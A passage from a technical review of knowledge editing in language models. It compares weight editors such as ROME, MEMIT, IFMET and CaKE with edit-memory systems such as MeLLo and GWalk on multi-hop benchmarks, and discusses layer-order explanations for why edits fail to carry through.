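Results on RippleEdit, a separate benchmark of two-hop questions, also suggest the gap can be small when there is only one edit. Zhong, Lu and colleagues tested four methods on it with Llama-2-7B. The figures below are simple averages over the benchmark's three parts, which cover popular, recent and random facts.

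| Method | Edit at the first hop | Edit at the second hop |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 40.2% | 38.6% |
| MeLLo | 45.2% | 75.1% |
| ICE | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| GWalk | 80.9% | 84.1% |

ROME comes within 5 points of MeLLo when the edit is at the first hop. Putting the edit in the prompt works much better than either, and nearly as well as GWalk. With a single edit, there is nothing to search for, so the loop helps less.

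### Did the weight edits take hold?

A low multi-hop score can mean that an edited model can't use its new facts, or that it never learned them. Zhong and colleagues measured recall of the edited facts separately and found that the models had learned most of them. The main results tables for PokeMQA and IRAKE don't include recall.

Gu and colleagues adjusted ROME and MEMIT for each batch size to keep them working. For the full counterfactual batch, they let MEMIT change only one layer instead of several. They also cut ROME's learning rate from 0.5 when editing one case to 0.000005 when editing all of them. A rate that low may protect the model from damage, but many of the edits may have had little effect.

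The results on MQuAKE-T are more favorable to weight editing. With the splitting prompt, the MEMIT-edited Llama-2 had a hop-wise accuracy of 24.0% with one case active and 20.1% with all active. MeLLo scored 0.2% and 4.0% with the same base model, so it followed the right path far less often. PokeMQA did much better than either, at about 60%.

Llama-2's training data may already have included some of these changes, since they happened between 2021 and 2023 and the model came out in 2023. Zhong and colleagues left Vicuna out of their test of weight editors on MQuAKE-T for this reason. Such prior exposure could also help explain why MEMIT scored 31.6% with Llama-2 and all cases active but 0.0% with the older GPT-J.

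### Newer weight editors

ROME and MEMIT date from 2022, and later methods try to limit the damage edits do. AlphaEdit adjusts each weight change to try to preserve the model's other facts. DiKE tries to separate the part of a subject's representation that concerns the edited fact from the rest. Wizwand's *Multi-hop Knowledge Editing on MQUAKE*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists these scores for Llama 3.

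| Method | Average | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiKE | 44.4% | 41.6% | 52.9% | 35.5% |
| ROME | 41.3% | 40.7% | 47.3% | 32.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 40.0% | 35.7% | 48.5% | 33.5% |
| MEMIT | 33.9% | 26.4% | 43.3% | 30.9% |
| No editing | 29.6% | 19.8% | 40.7% | 27.4% |

DiKE's score is close to PokeMQA's 48.2% with one case active, but the two are not comparable because they come from different sets of results. ROME scores 41.3% here and only 15.3% in Liu and colleagues' test with Llama-3-8B.

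The dataset is probably not the main difference. Wizwand doesn't state which version of MQuAKE the scores are for, but the averages indicate that it is MQuAKE's own revised counterfactual subset. For four of the five rows, weighting the scores by the number of two-, three- and four-hop cases in that subset gives the listed average to within 0.01 points.

The unedited model's score of 29.6% is strange because the edits in that subset always change the final answer, so a model that has never seen them should almost never give the new one. Either that score was measured against the old answers, or the scoring rule is much more lenient than an exact match. If all five rows use the new answers, editing adds between 4 and 15 points.

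The listing also gives no batch size, so it is weak evidence about how DiKE or AlphaEdit would compare with a memory system. DiKE beats ROME by only 3 points and AlphaEdit scores slightly below it, so neither shows a large advance on multi-hop questions. AlphaEdit may compare better on larger batches than the one tested.

### The same system with different base models

Memory systems have a reproduction problem of their own. DeepEdit's scores on the hard set, with all cases active, vary enormously.

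| Base model | Tested by | DeepEdit's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | Wang, Chen and colleagues | 49.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | Wang, Chen and colleagues | 48.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | Wang, Chen and colleagues | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Liu and colleagues | 12.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Liu and colleagues | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Liu and colleagues | 7.2% |

The results for the open models agree fairly well. However, GPT-4o-mini scores less than a sixth of what GPT-3.5 does, even though it is newer and generally stronger. The scoring rule can't explain this gap, because Liu and colleagues use the more lenient any-of-three rule.

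The cause is probably the difference between completion and chat models. The GPT-3.5 version that Wang, Chen and colleagues used and text-davinci-003 are both completion models, which continue a text from wherever it stops. DeepEdit needs this because the model has to add one sentence at a time to an unfinished chain. GPT-4o-mini is a chat model, which tends to write a full reply. This is a guess, but it would be easy to check by reading some of the outputs.

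Zhong, Lu and colleagues found a more extreme version of the problem when they tested DeepEdit with Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. It scored under 1% with both models at every batch size, and they report that such models often wrote irrelevant text or ignored the format of the worked examples. They thank DeepEdit's developers for helping with the tests, so a careless setup seems less likely.

MeLLo has the same weakness. With Llama-3-8B and all cases active, it scored 2.3% in Zhong, Lu and colleagues' test and 14.3% in Liu and colleagues'. The test sets differ, but not enough to explain a sixfold gap.

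When a model fails to follow the required format, even an old weight editor such as MEND can perform about as well as an edit-memory system. Zhong, Lu and colleagues compared MEND, MeLLo and GWalk on their conflict-free set, with all the edits active.

| Base model | MEND | MeLLo | GWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 7.2% | 6.8% | 56.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.8% | 21.3% | 54.4% |

ROME scored under 1% with both models. GWalk is much steadier than MeLLo, probably because it relies more on its program and less on the model.

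Builders therefore can't infer much from a published score about how a system will do with another model. Running a few dozen questions with that model and counting how many outputs the program can parse would catch the worst failures before a full evaluation.

### Questions that no edit should affect

Weight editing can damage facts that nobody meant to change. An edit memory leaves the weights intact, but the system can still give a wrong answer by applying an irrelevant edit.

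Wang, Chen and colleagues measured this with all the edits applied at once on CounterFact, a dataset of invented edits to single facts. The dataset's specificity test uses questions about other facts that share an edited fact's original object. For example, if an edit moves one company's headquarters away from London, a test question might be about another company based there.

| Llama-2-7B with | Specificity | Loss from editing |
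|---|---|---|
| No editing | 85.3% | – |
| DeepEdit | 84.1% | 1.2 points |
| MeLLo | 82.7% | 2.6 points |
| MEMIT | 80.9% | 4.4 points |
| MEND | 57.8% | 27.5 points |

MEND does serious harm on this measure, but MEMIT scores less than 2 points below MeLLo. The difference between a good weight editor and a simple memory system is much smaller here than on multi-hop questions.

A memory system has one chance to apply the wrong edit on a CounterFact question, which involves only one fact, and four chances on a four-hop question. Wang, Chen and colleagues ran a multi-hop test in which the memory held only edits from other cases. MeLLo lost 1.5 points and DeepEdit lost almost nothing, but the memory was probably small.

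Zhong, Lu and colleagues provide a better test because they score unedited cases separately as the memory grows. The table shows accuracy on those cases with Qwen2.5-7B, using the masked subset.

| System | One case edited | 100 edited | 1,000 edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLo | 40.6% | 40.2% | 40.9% |
| DeepEdit | 36.4% | 30.6% | 31.9% |
| GWalk | 65.4% | 65.3% | 63.4% |

Scores for MeLLo and GWalk barely change. DeepEdit loses about 5 points, and with Llama-3-8B it falls from 22.9% to 15.0%. These drops are consistent with DeepEdit prioritizing edits over the model's own steps.

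The same researchers scored MEND on unedited cases in the conflict-free set. With 100 cases edited, Vicuna-7B got 13.3% of the unedited ones right using MEND, compared with 19.4% using MeLLo and 57.5% using GWalk. The tables have no score for the unedited model, so these figures don't show how much damage MEND did. GWalk's lead could come mostly from splitting the question well.

Anyone who can write to an edit memory can change the system's answers, so builders have to protect it from tampering as they would any other important database.

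### Questions with more than one answer

In MQuAKE, each fact has one object and each edit replaces it. Many real facts are lists, such as the actors in a film or the shareholders of a company. Cheng, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *COMPKE*, built a benchmark of 11,924 questions about such facts. An edit changes a set of objects $O$ into a new set $O'$, so it can add some entries, remove others and keep the rest:

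$$\text{added} = O' \setminus O, \qquad \text{removed} = O \setminus O', \qquad \text{kept} = O \cap O'$$

The questions also combine sets. One asks where both *Christine* and *Pacific Heights* were filmed. Before the edit, *Christine* has one location, Los Angeles, and *Pacific Heights* has Los Angeles and San Francisco, so the answer is Los Angeles. The edit changes the locations for *Christine* to San Francisco, Los Angeles and New York, so the answer becomes San Francisco and Los Angeles.

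A loop that carries one entity from hop to hop can't answer questions of this kind without changes. It has to keep a list, look up every entry and then find the overlap. Cheng and colleagues therefore gave MeLLo and PokeMQA new worked examples of such questions. With its original examples, MeLLo sometimes left out the step that compares the two lists.

The accuracy score is the average of two measures: how many of the newly correct names the model gives, and how many it gives of the names that were correct both before and after the edit.

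| Base model | MEMIT, one edited | MeLLo, one edited | PokeMQA, one edited | MEMIT, 3,000 edited | MeLLo, 3,000 edited | PokeMQA, 3,000 edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.4% | 3.8% | 3.1% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.6% | 15.6% | 13.5% | 2.0% | 10.8% | 7.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.1% | 16.0% | 13.3% | 17.1% | 11.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | – | 47.1% | 24.2% | – | 35.6% | 21.2% |
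| GPT-4o-mini | – | 23.6% | 39.5% | – | 20.5% | 31.7% |

Memory systems usually outperform MEMIT, but in the smallest batch MEMIT beats both of them on all three open models. After reading MEMIT's answers, Cheng and colleagues attribute much of this lead to overfitting, in which the edited model repeats the new fact in response to any related question.

As the paper describes them, neither of the two measures penalises extra names. In the filming example, a model that only recited the edit would list San Francisco, Los Angeles and New York, and would get full marks even though New York is wrong.

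However, overfitting doesn't explain MEMIT's result on Llama-3.1-8B, where it gave only 4.9% of the newly correct names but 33.2% of the ones that hadn't changed. An unedited model would produce much the same pattern, so most of the edits probably failed. That would also explain why the score barely fell with 3,000 cases edited. MEMIT has the best average on this model mainly because it didn't change the old answers.

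On the two Qwen models, weight editing shows the more familiar decline in accuracy as more cases are edited. On Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT scored 24.5% to MeLLo's 13.8% with 100 cases edited, but fell to 2.0% with 3,000. Cheng and colleagues report that models with edited weights often stopped writing coherent answers at batches of 100 or more.

In the paper's abstract, the 39.5% on GPT-4o-mini is MeLLo's score, but in the results table it is PokeMQA's, and MeLLo's is 23.6%. MeLLo leads PokeMQA on the other four models at every batch size shown, so the two labels may have been swapped in the table's GPT-4o-mini row. If the table is right, MeLLo scores about half as high on GPT-4o-mini as on GPT-3.5. Either way, the better memory system gets about 39% on GPT-4o-mini and under 4% on Qwen2.5-3B, which is too small to follow the prompts reliably.

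## What external memory leaves unchanged inside the model

An edit memory changes a system's answers without changing the base model. In the Kushner example, MeLLo should answer Ottawa, but the same model without the loop still answers Washington.

The model also keeps using old facts wherever the software doesn't search the memory. If a letter-writing tool skipped that search, a model trained before July 2026 would address a letter for the British prime minister to Andy Burnham's predecessor, whatever the memory contained. Reason-KE and similar trained systems have the same limit, because they still need the new fact in the prompt.

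How serious this is depends on whether weight editing could do better, and on whether anyone needs it to.

### The case against changing the weights

Zhong and colleagues concluded that weight editors were "hard coding" new facts through local changes instead of integrating them into the model's knowledge. Their evidence was the gap between edited models' recall of the new facts and their accuracy on multi-hop questions. After seeing similar failures with Llama-2, Gu and colleagues wrote that "parameter-updating may not be the answer to knowledge editing". Fu and colleagues blame the design of these methods, which treat each fact as a separate key-value pair, although multi-hop questions require the model to combine facts.

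The strongest version of the argument for external memory is that a model hardly knows a fact if it can repeat it but can't use it. If an outside program has to work out every consequence anyway, the fact may as well be stored outside the model too, where people can inspect and delete it.

Unedited models also sometimes fail to combine facts they can recall. Before editing, GPT-J could recall every fact in the original chains but answered only 40.5% of the original questions correctly when it had to answer directly. So a failure to combine two facts doesn't prove that someone edited one of them into the model, but the drop to 7% after editing with MEMIT shows that editing made the problem much worse.

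### The case for judging the whole system

A defender of edit memories can reply that users want correct answers and have little reason to care whether a fact came from the weights or a list. The loop's written reasoning also affects its final answer, because each intermediate answer determines the next subquestion, as in the WALL-E case. A model that answers first and explains afterwards may give reasons that played no part in its answer. Gu and colleagues likewise argue that PokeMQA's steps can serve as a more reliable explanation of its answers.

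This holds only when the model follows the procedure, which it didn't in the Buckcherry case. Even then, the chain shows how the system got from one fact to the next, but it doesn't show whether the model could have connected the facts by itself. At an unedited hop, the answer still comes from the model's weights, with no explanation.

### Why an edit can miss the second hop

Another possibility is that weight editors put the new fact in the wrong place. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, 28 in GPT-J, and each layer updates a vector for every token. Within one pass, information only moves up the stack, so layer 5 can't use a result that first appears in layer 15.

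Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied how unedited models complete sentences such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To find out which entity a vector represented, they copied it into another prompt that made the model describe it. When Llama-2-13B answered correctly, the intermediate entity (here John Lennon) first appeared around layer 8 of 40 on average, at the end of the phrase describing it. The final answer (Yoko Ono) first appeared around layer 17 on average, at the last token of the prompt.

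*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* applies this idea to editing. Suppose an edit changes Spain's capital from Madrid to Hartford. Given the prompt "The capital of Spain is", the model's early layers retrieve facts about Spain at the word "Spain". Editing those layers changes what they retrieve, so the model answers "Hartford".

Suppose the question asks for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship. The prompt doesn't contain the word "Spain", so the model has to infer the country first. By the time "Spain" reaches the last token, the computation has passed the edited layers, and later layers retrieve Madrid as the capital.

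Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, describe the problem with a formula for the output of an edited feed-forward layer:

$$\text{output}(x) = Wx + G(x)\,\delta(x)$$

Here $W$ is the original weight matrix, $x$ is the input and $\delta(x)$ is the change made by the edit. The gate $G(x)$ is 1 when the input represents the edited subject and 0 otherwise. If "Spain" appears only after the edited layer, the gate stays at 0 and the edit has no effect.

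The measurements on GPT-J fit this account. In two-hop questions, the signal for the intermediate entity at the last token peaked in layers 15 to 17, and the signal for the answer peaked in layers 21 to 24. Suppressing the intermediate entity in the feed-forward outputs of layers 17 to 21 made the answer less likely, while suppressing an unrelated token had almost no effect. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), which studies 100 two-hop questions from MQuAKE, reports a similar division in GPT-2 Large. It finds a cluster of activity in layers 17 to 22, separate from the early layers that retrieve single facts, and cautiously links it to combining facts.

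The clearest test uses PMET, an early-layer editor related to MEMIT. The table shows GPT-J's accuracy on two sets of about 300 two-hop questions.

| Model | Edited fact is the first hop | Edited fact is the second hop |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited, scored on the old answers | 50.6% | 41.7% |
| Edited with PMET, scored on the new answers | 64.3% | 2.9% |

If layer order is the cause, a late-layer editor should have the opposite weakness, and Yao and colleagues found that it does. WISE, which changes later layers, scored 49.9% on Llama-3-8B for first-hop edits and 67.4% for second-hop edits. ROME scored 16.7% for first-hop edits and 7.8% for second-hop edits.

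### Adding a second edit in later layers

IFMET, the method in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, edits each fact twice. The first edit uses a direct prompt, "The capital city of Spain is", and changes layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J. The second uses a two-hop prompt, such as "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is", and changes layers 16 to 20. IFMET builds the second prompt using a fact that leads to the edited subject, which it takes from Wikidata or the model itself.

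Both edits look for new weights $\hat{W}$ that minimise

$$\lambda\lVert \hat{W}K_0 - WK_0 \rVert^2 + \lVert \hat{W}K_E - V_E \rVert^2$$

The columns of $K_0$ are inputs whose outputs should stay the same. $K_E$ contains the inputs for the edited facts, and $V_E$ contains the outputs that would produce the new answers. A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to preserving old behaviour.

The table shows accuracy on the 3,000-case subset with one case edited at a time. The last three columns group the cases by where the edits fall in the chain.

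| Method | How GPT-J answers | All cases | Near the start | In the middle | Near the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMET | Directly | 11.2% | 12.1% | 16.1% | 6.5% |
| IFMET | Directly | 23.0% | 20.2% | 15.3% | 33.4% |
| PMET | With written steps | 17.0% | 19.8% | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| IFMET | With written steps | 31.0% | 31.7% | 19.5% | 35.2% |

The largest gains are on edits to facts near the end of the reasoning chain, as the layer account predicts. Most of the gain depends on the second edit using two-hop prompts and changing later layers. On a smaller test set, PMET scored 15.9% and IFMET 28.4%. Using two-hop prompts but editing only early layers scored 15.1%, and editing later layers with direct prompts scored 17.7%.

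The IFMET paper builds the two-hop prompts for its second edit from facts in MQuAKE and doesn't describe removing those that appear in the test questions, so the second edit may have used some of the facts being tested. For example, if the test asks about Picasso's country, the second edit may have used Picasso too. This overlap probably doesn't explain most of the gain, because IFMET still scored 26.9% with Llama-2-7B when the model generated the preceding facts itself, compared with 16.4% for PMET.

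The second edit also damages some neighbouring facts. In the GPT-J test, the share that stayed correct fell from 78.6% with PMET to 69.9% with IFMET.

### Copying one edit into several layers

*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* tries the simpler remedy of making the same ROME edit separately in several layers of GPT-J, then loading all the edited layers into one model. The model has to answer without writing any steps.

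| Layers edited | Edit at first hop: fact recalled | Edit at first hop: two-hop accuracy | Edit at second hop: fact recalled | Edit at second hop: two-hop accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5% | 28.3% | 79.7% | 3.9% |
| 20 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 28.1% | 10.0% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 97.5% | 23.3% | 91.6% | 39.8% |

The paper's main result is a rise in average accuracy from 16.1% to 31.6%. All of the gain comes from second-hop edits, since accuracy on first-hop edits fell by 5 points.

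Editing only layer 20 isn't enough because the model often fails to produce the new fact when the prompt is reworded. ROME attaches a fact to a vector for its subject, and this vector varies more with wording in later layers. The average similarity between the vectors for an original prompt and a rephrased one fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25.

The extra copies seriously damage the model. On CounterFact, specificity fell from 76.3% with one edited layer to 17.0% with six, so most of the neighbouring facts changed too. The fluency score fell from 621 to 290, which indicates very repetitive text.

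The edited models also tended to stop at the intermediate answer. For example, if an edit makes the Eiffel Tower the world's tallest building, a model asked which country the world's tallest building is in may answer "Eiffel Tower" instead of "France". When the researchers ruled out the intermediate answer, the six-layer model's correct responses rose from 23 to 52, while the unedited model's rose only from 121 to 125. These counts don't match the accuracy table, so the direction of the changes is more reliable than their size.

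ROME doesn't seem to erase the old fact either. In 46% of cases, the original answer was still among the model's ten most likely next tokens. Adding copies strengthens the new answer but also makes it more likely to appear where it doesn't belong.

### Training the model to use the new fact

CaKE (circuit-aware knowledge editing) trains the model on small exercises that require the new fact. If the edit makes someone a citizen of Japan, one exercise describes three people wearing different colours and asks for the citizenship of the person in green. The model must then recall the fact without seeing the person's name next to the question. Another exercise puts Japan on page 6 of a book and China on page 72, then asks which page shows that person's country. The model has to recall Japan and then use it to find the page.

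The invented colours and page numbers keep the exercises from revealing MQuAKE's answers. CaKE fine-tunes the model with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices, in this case to every layer. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B on the original 3,000-case subset.

| Method | Accuracy on single facts | Multi-hop accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 76.3% | 11.5% |
| ROME | 86.8% | 17.6% |
| IFMET | 81.9% | 23.2% |
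| LoRA on the new facts alone | 66.0% | 27.6% |
| CaKE | 90.6% | 57.3% |

Yao and colleagues wrote their own version of IFMET because its code wasn't public. They report 16.1% for MeLLo but note that the model struggled to follow its prompt, so CaKE's large lead over MeLLo is not good evidence against edit memories in general.

CaKE's 57.3% is more than double the 27.0% that the unedited model scored on the original questions, so the exercises probably taught the model something about combining facts as well as the facts themselves. Training on the same exercises with unedited facts would help separate the two effects.

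Model size may also matter. On Llama-3-70B, plain LoRA reached 53.2% and CaKE 65.4%. The larger model was much better at using new facts even without CaKE's exercises.

CaKE seems to do little general damage. Llama-3-8B's scores on four tests of knowledge, common sense and reasoning all stayed within 1 point of the original model's. Those tests might not detect damage to neighbouring facts, which was the main problem with copying ROME edits.

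### What layer order doesn't explain

A model can store a fact in the right layers and still not use it. Yao and colleagues examined questions where Llama-3-8B knew both facts but gave the wrong final answer. In the worst group, they could detect the intermediate entity at the last token in only 17.7% of cases, compared with 67.8% for questions answered correctly. In a milder group they found it in 59.8%, but the model still often failed to produce the answer. Adding a new fact to the later layers won't help if the intermediate entity doesn't reach them or its signal is too weak to trigger the lookup. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise cites evidence that later layers often don't use a correctly retrieved intermediate entity.

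Biran and colleagues tested whether processing a vector through the early layers again would help, by copying it from a later layer back into an earlier one and letting the model continue. This corrected between 32% and 66% of failures, depending on the model and the token. But a question counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs. The result shows that the models often contained what was needed to answer, but the method isn't a practical way to get the answer because nobody knows in advance which pair to use.

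The layers also don't follow the order of the hops as neatly as the basic account suggests. In three of the six models that Biran and colleagues studied, the intermediate entity first appeared at the last token slightly later, on average, than the final answer. The averages cover different sets of questions, so they don't prove that the answer appeared first on any given question. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether internal reasoning follows the order of the hops and looks for other mechanisms that could explain correct answers.

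Storage can't be the whole problem, because models also have trouble combining facts that are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years, stated which other people were born in the same years, and asked for the birth year of one of those other people. The largest transformers scored about 50%, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. The test doesn't show what the leading models at the end of 2026 can do without writing out intermediate steps, because they are far larger than the models tested.

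### Letting an edited model write its steps

Writing an intermediate answer should avoid the layer problem. Once "Spain" is in the text, the next lookup can start from the first layer. Zhong and colleagues compared direct answers with written reasoning on MQuAKE-T, editing GPT-J for one case at a time.

| GPT-J | Every fact in the chain recalled | Direct answer | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
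| Unedited, scored on the old answers | 100.0% | 34.3% | 46.8% |
| MEND | 98.5% | 16.0% | 38.2% |
| ROME | 97.7% | 0.3% | 11.3% |
| MEMIT | 98.9% | 0.3% | 4.8% |

The MEND result is good evidence that an edited model can contain a new fact but fail to use it without writing out its reasoning. Written reasoning raises the MEND-edited model's score by 22.2 points, compared with 12.5 for the unedited model. Zhong and colleagues also conclude that edited models struggle to use new knowledge internally and do better when they state the facts explicitly.

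ROME and MEMIT leave the model with nearly perfect recall of the separate facts, but it still fails on most questions, so the result doesn't show that written steps are enough. These failures are hard to explain with the layer account, because an early-layer edit should work once the model has written the intermediate answer. The edits may depend too much on exact wording, or they may disrupt the written reasoning, but the scores aren't enough to tell which.

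MEND's gain may also be specific to this dataset. Zhong and colleagues suggest that MEND is particularly good at editing certain relations, such as head of state. On the counterfactual cases, written reasoning raised MEND's score only from 8.0% to 11.7%. The comparison also scores only final answers, so some of the written reasoning could be wrong.

### Unnecessary, unreliable or impossible?

People who criticise weight editing can mean three things: that correct answers don't require it, that current methods are unreliable, or that it can't work.

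The results support the claim that a model can answer correctly without internal editing, as long as every question goes through the loop. The better memory systems beat ROME and MEMIT by a wide margin on large batches. Biran and colleagues, who study internal reasoning, also expect written reasoning to be far more effective if accuracy is the only goal.

The evidence that internal editing is not yet reliable is even stronger. IFMET roughly doubles a low score, and copying ROME edits ruins much of the model's other output. CaKE does much better but still gets about two in five counterfactual cases wrong on Llama-3-8B. Researchers were still working on the problem in November 2026, when *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* called it the "two-hop curse".

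CaKE edits weights and succeeds on more than half the cases, which is hard to explain if weight edits can only produce isolated phrases. The results contradict the claim that internal editing is impossible. "Hard coding" may fairly describe what ROME and MEMIT did in 2023, but methods that change weights are not all limited to it.

### Where a memory can't stand in

An edit memory can't remove knowledge from a model. If the model has learned someone's private address, a stored edit can make the system give a different answer, but the address remains in the weights. Anyone who can run the model without the edit memory may be able to extract the address. Deleting the edit also restores the old answer, which is useful for correcting a mistaken edit but not for erasing information.

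Current weight editors aren't a dependable solution either. *ThinkEval* (Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2025) tested whether a chain of simple questions could recover a fact that an editor had supposedly replaced. In the paper's example, an edit changes Harry Potter's school from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny. The model still places him in Gryffindor and Gryffindor at Hogwarts, so two more questions reveal the original school. In a case study of AlphaEdit, such questions recovered the original fact in more than 80% of samples.

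Fixing this is difficult because the remaining facts may be ones that the editor is supposed to preserve. For example, Gryffindor belongs to Hogwarts, and an editor that changed this to hide Harry's school would damage other correct answers. Baser and colleagues tested five weight editors and found that all of them struggled to balance hiding a fact with preserving others. Someone can also get around an edit by splitting a question into single facts, which is the same step that helps a memory system apply an edit.

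A memory is also a poor substitute for weight editing in research on how models reason. Changing a fact in the weights lets researchers test which answers depend on it and which layers use it. Putting the fact in a prompt tests something else because, as the IFMET paper points out, models use different mechanisms for supplied facts than for stored knowledge.

The same paper gives practical reasons to keep working on internal editing, including the cost of longer prompts, the difficulty of finding the right edit and the risk of attacks through outside text. A good memory system can reduce all three problems, but it faces a firmer limit when a company releases a model's weights. Even if the company includes an edit memory and the code to use it, people who run the model without them will get the old facts.
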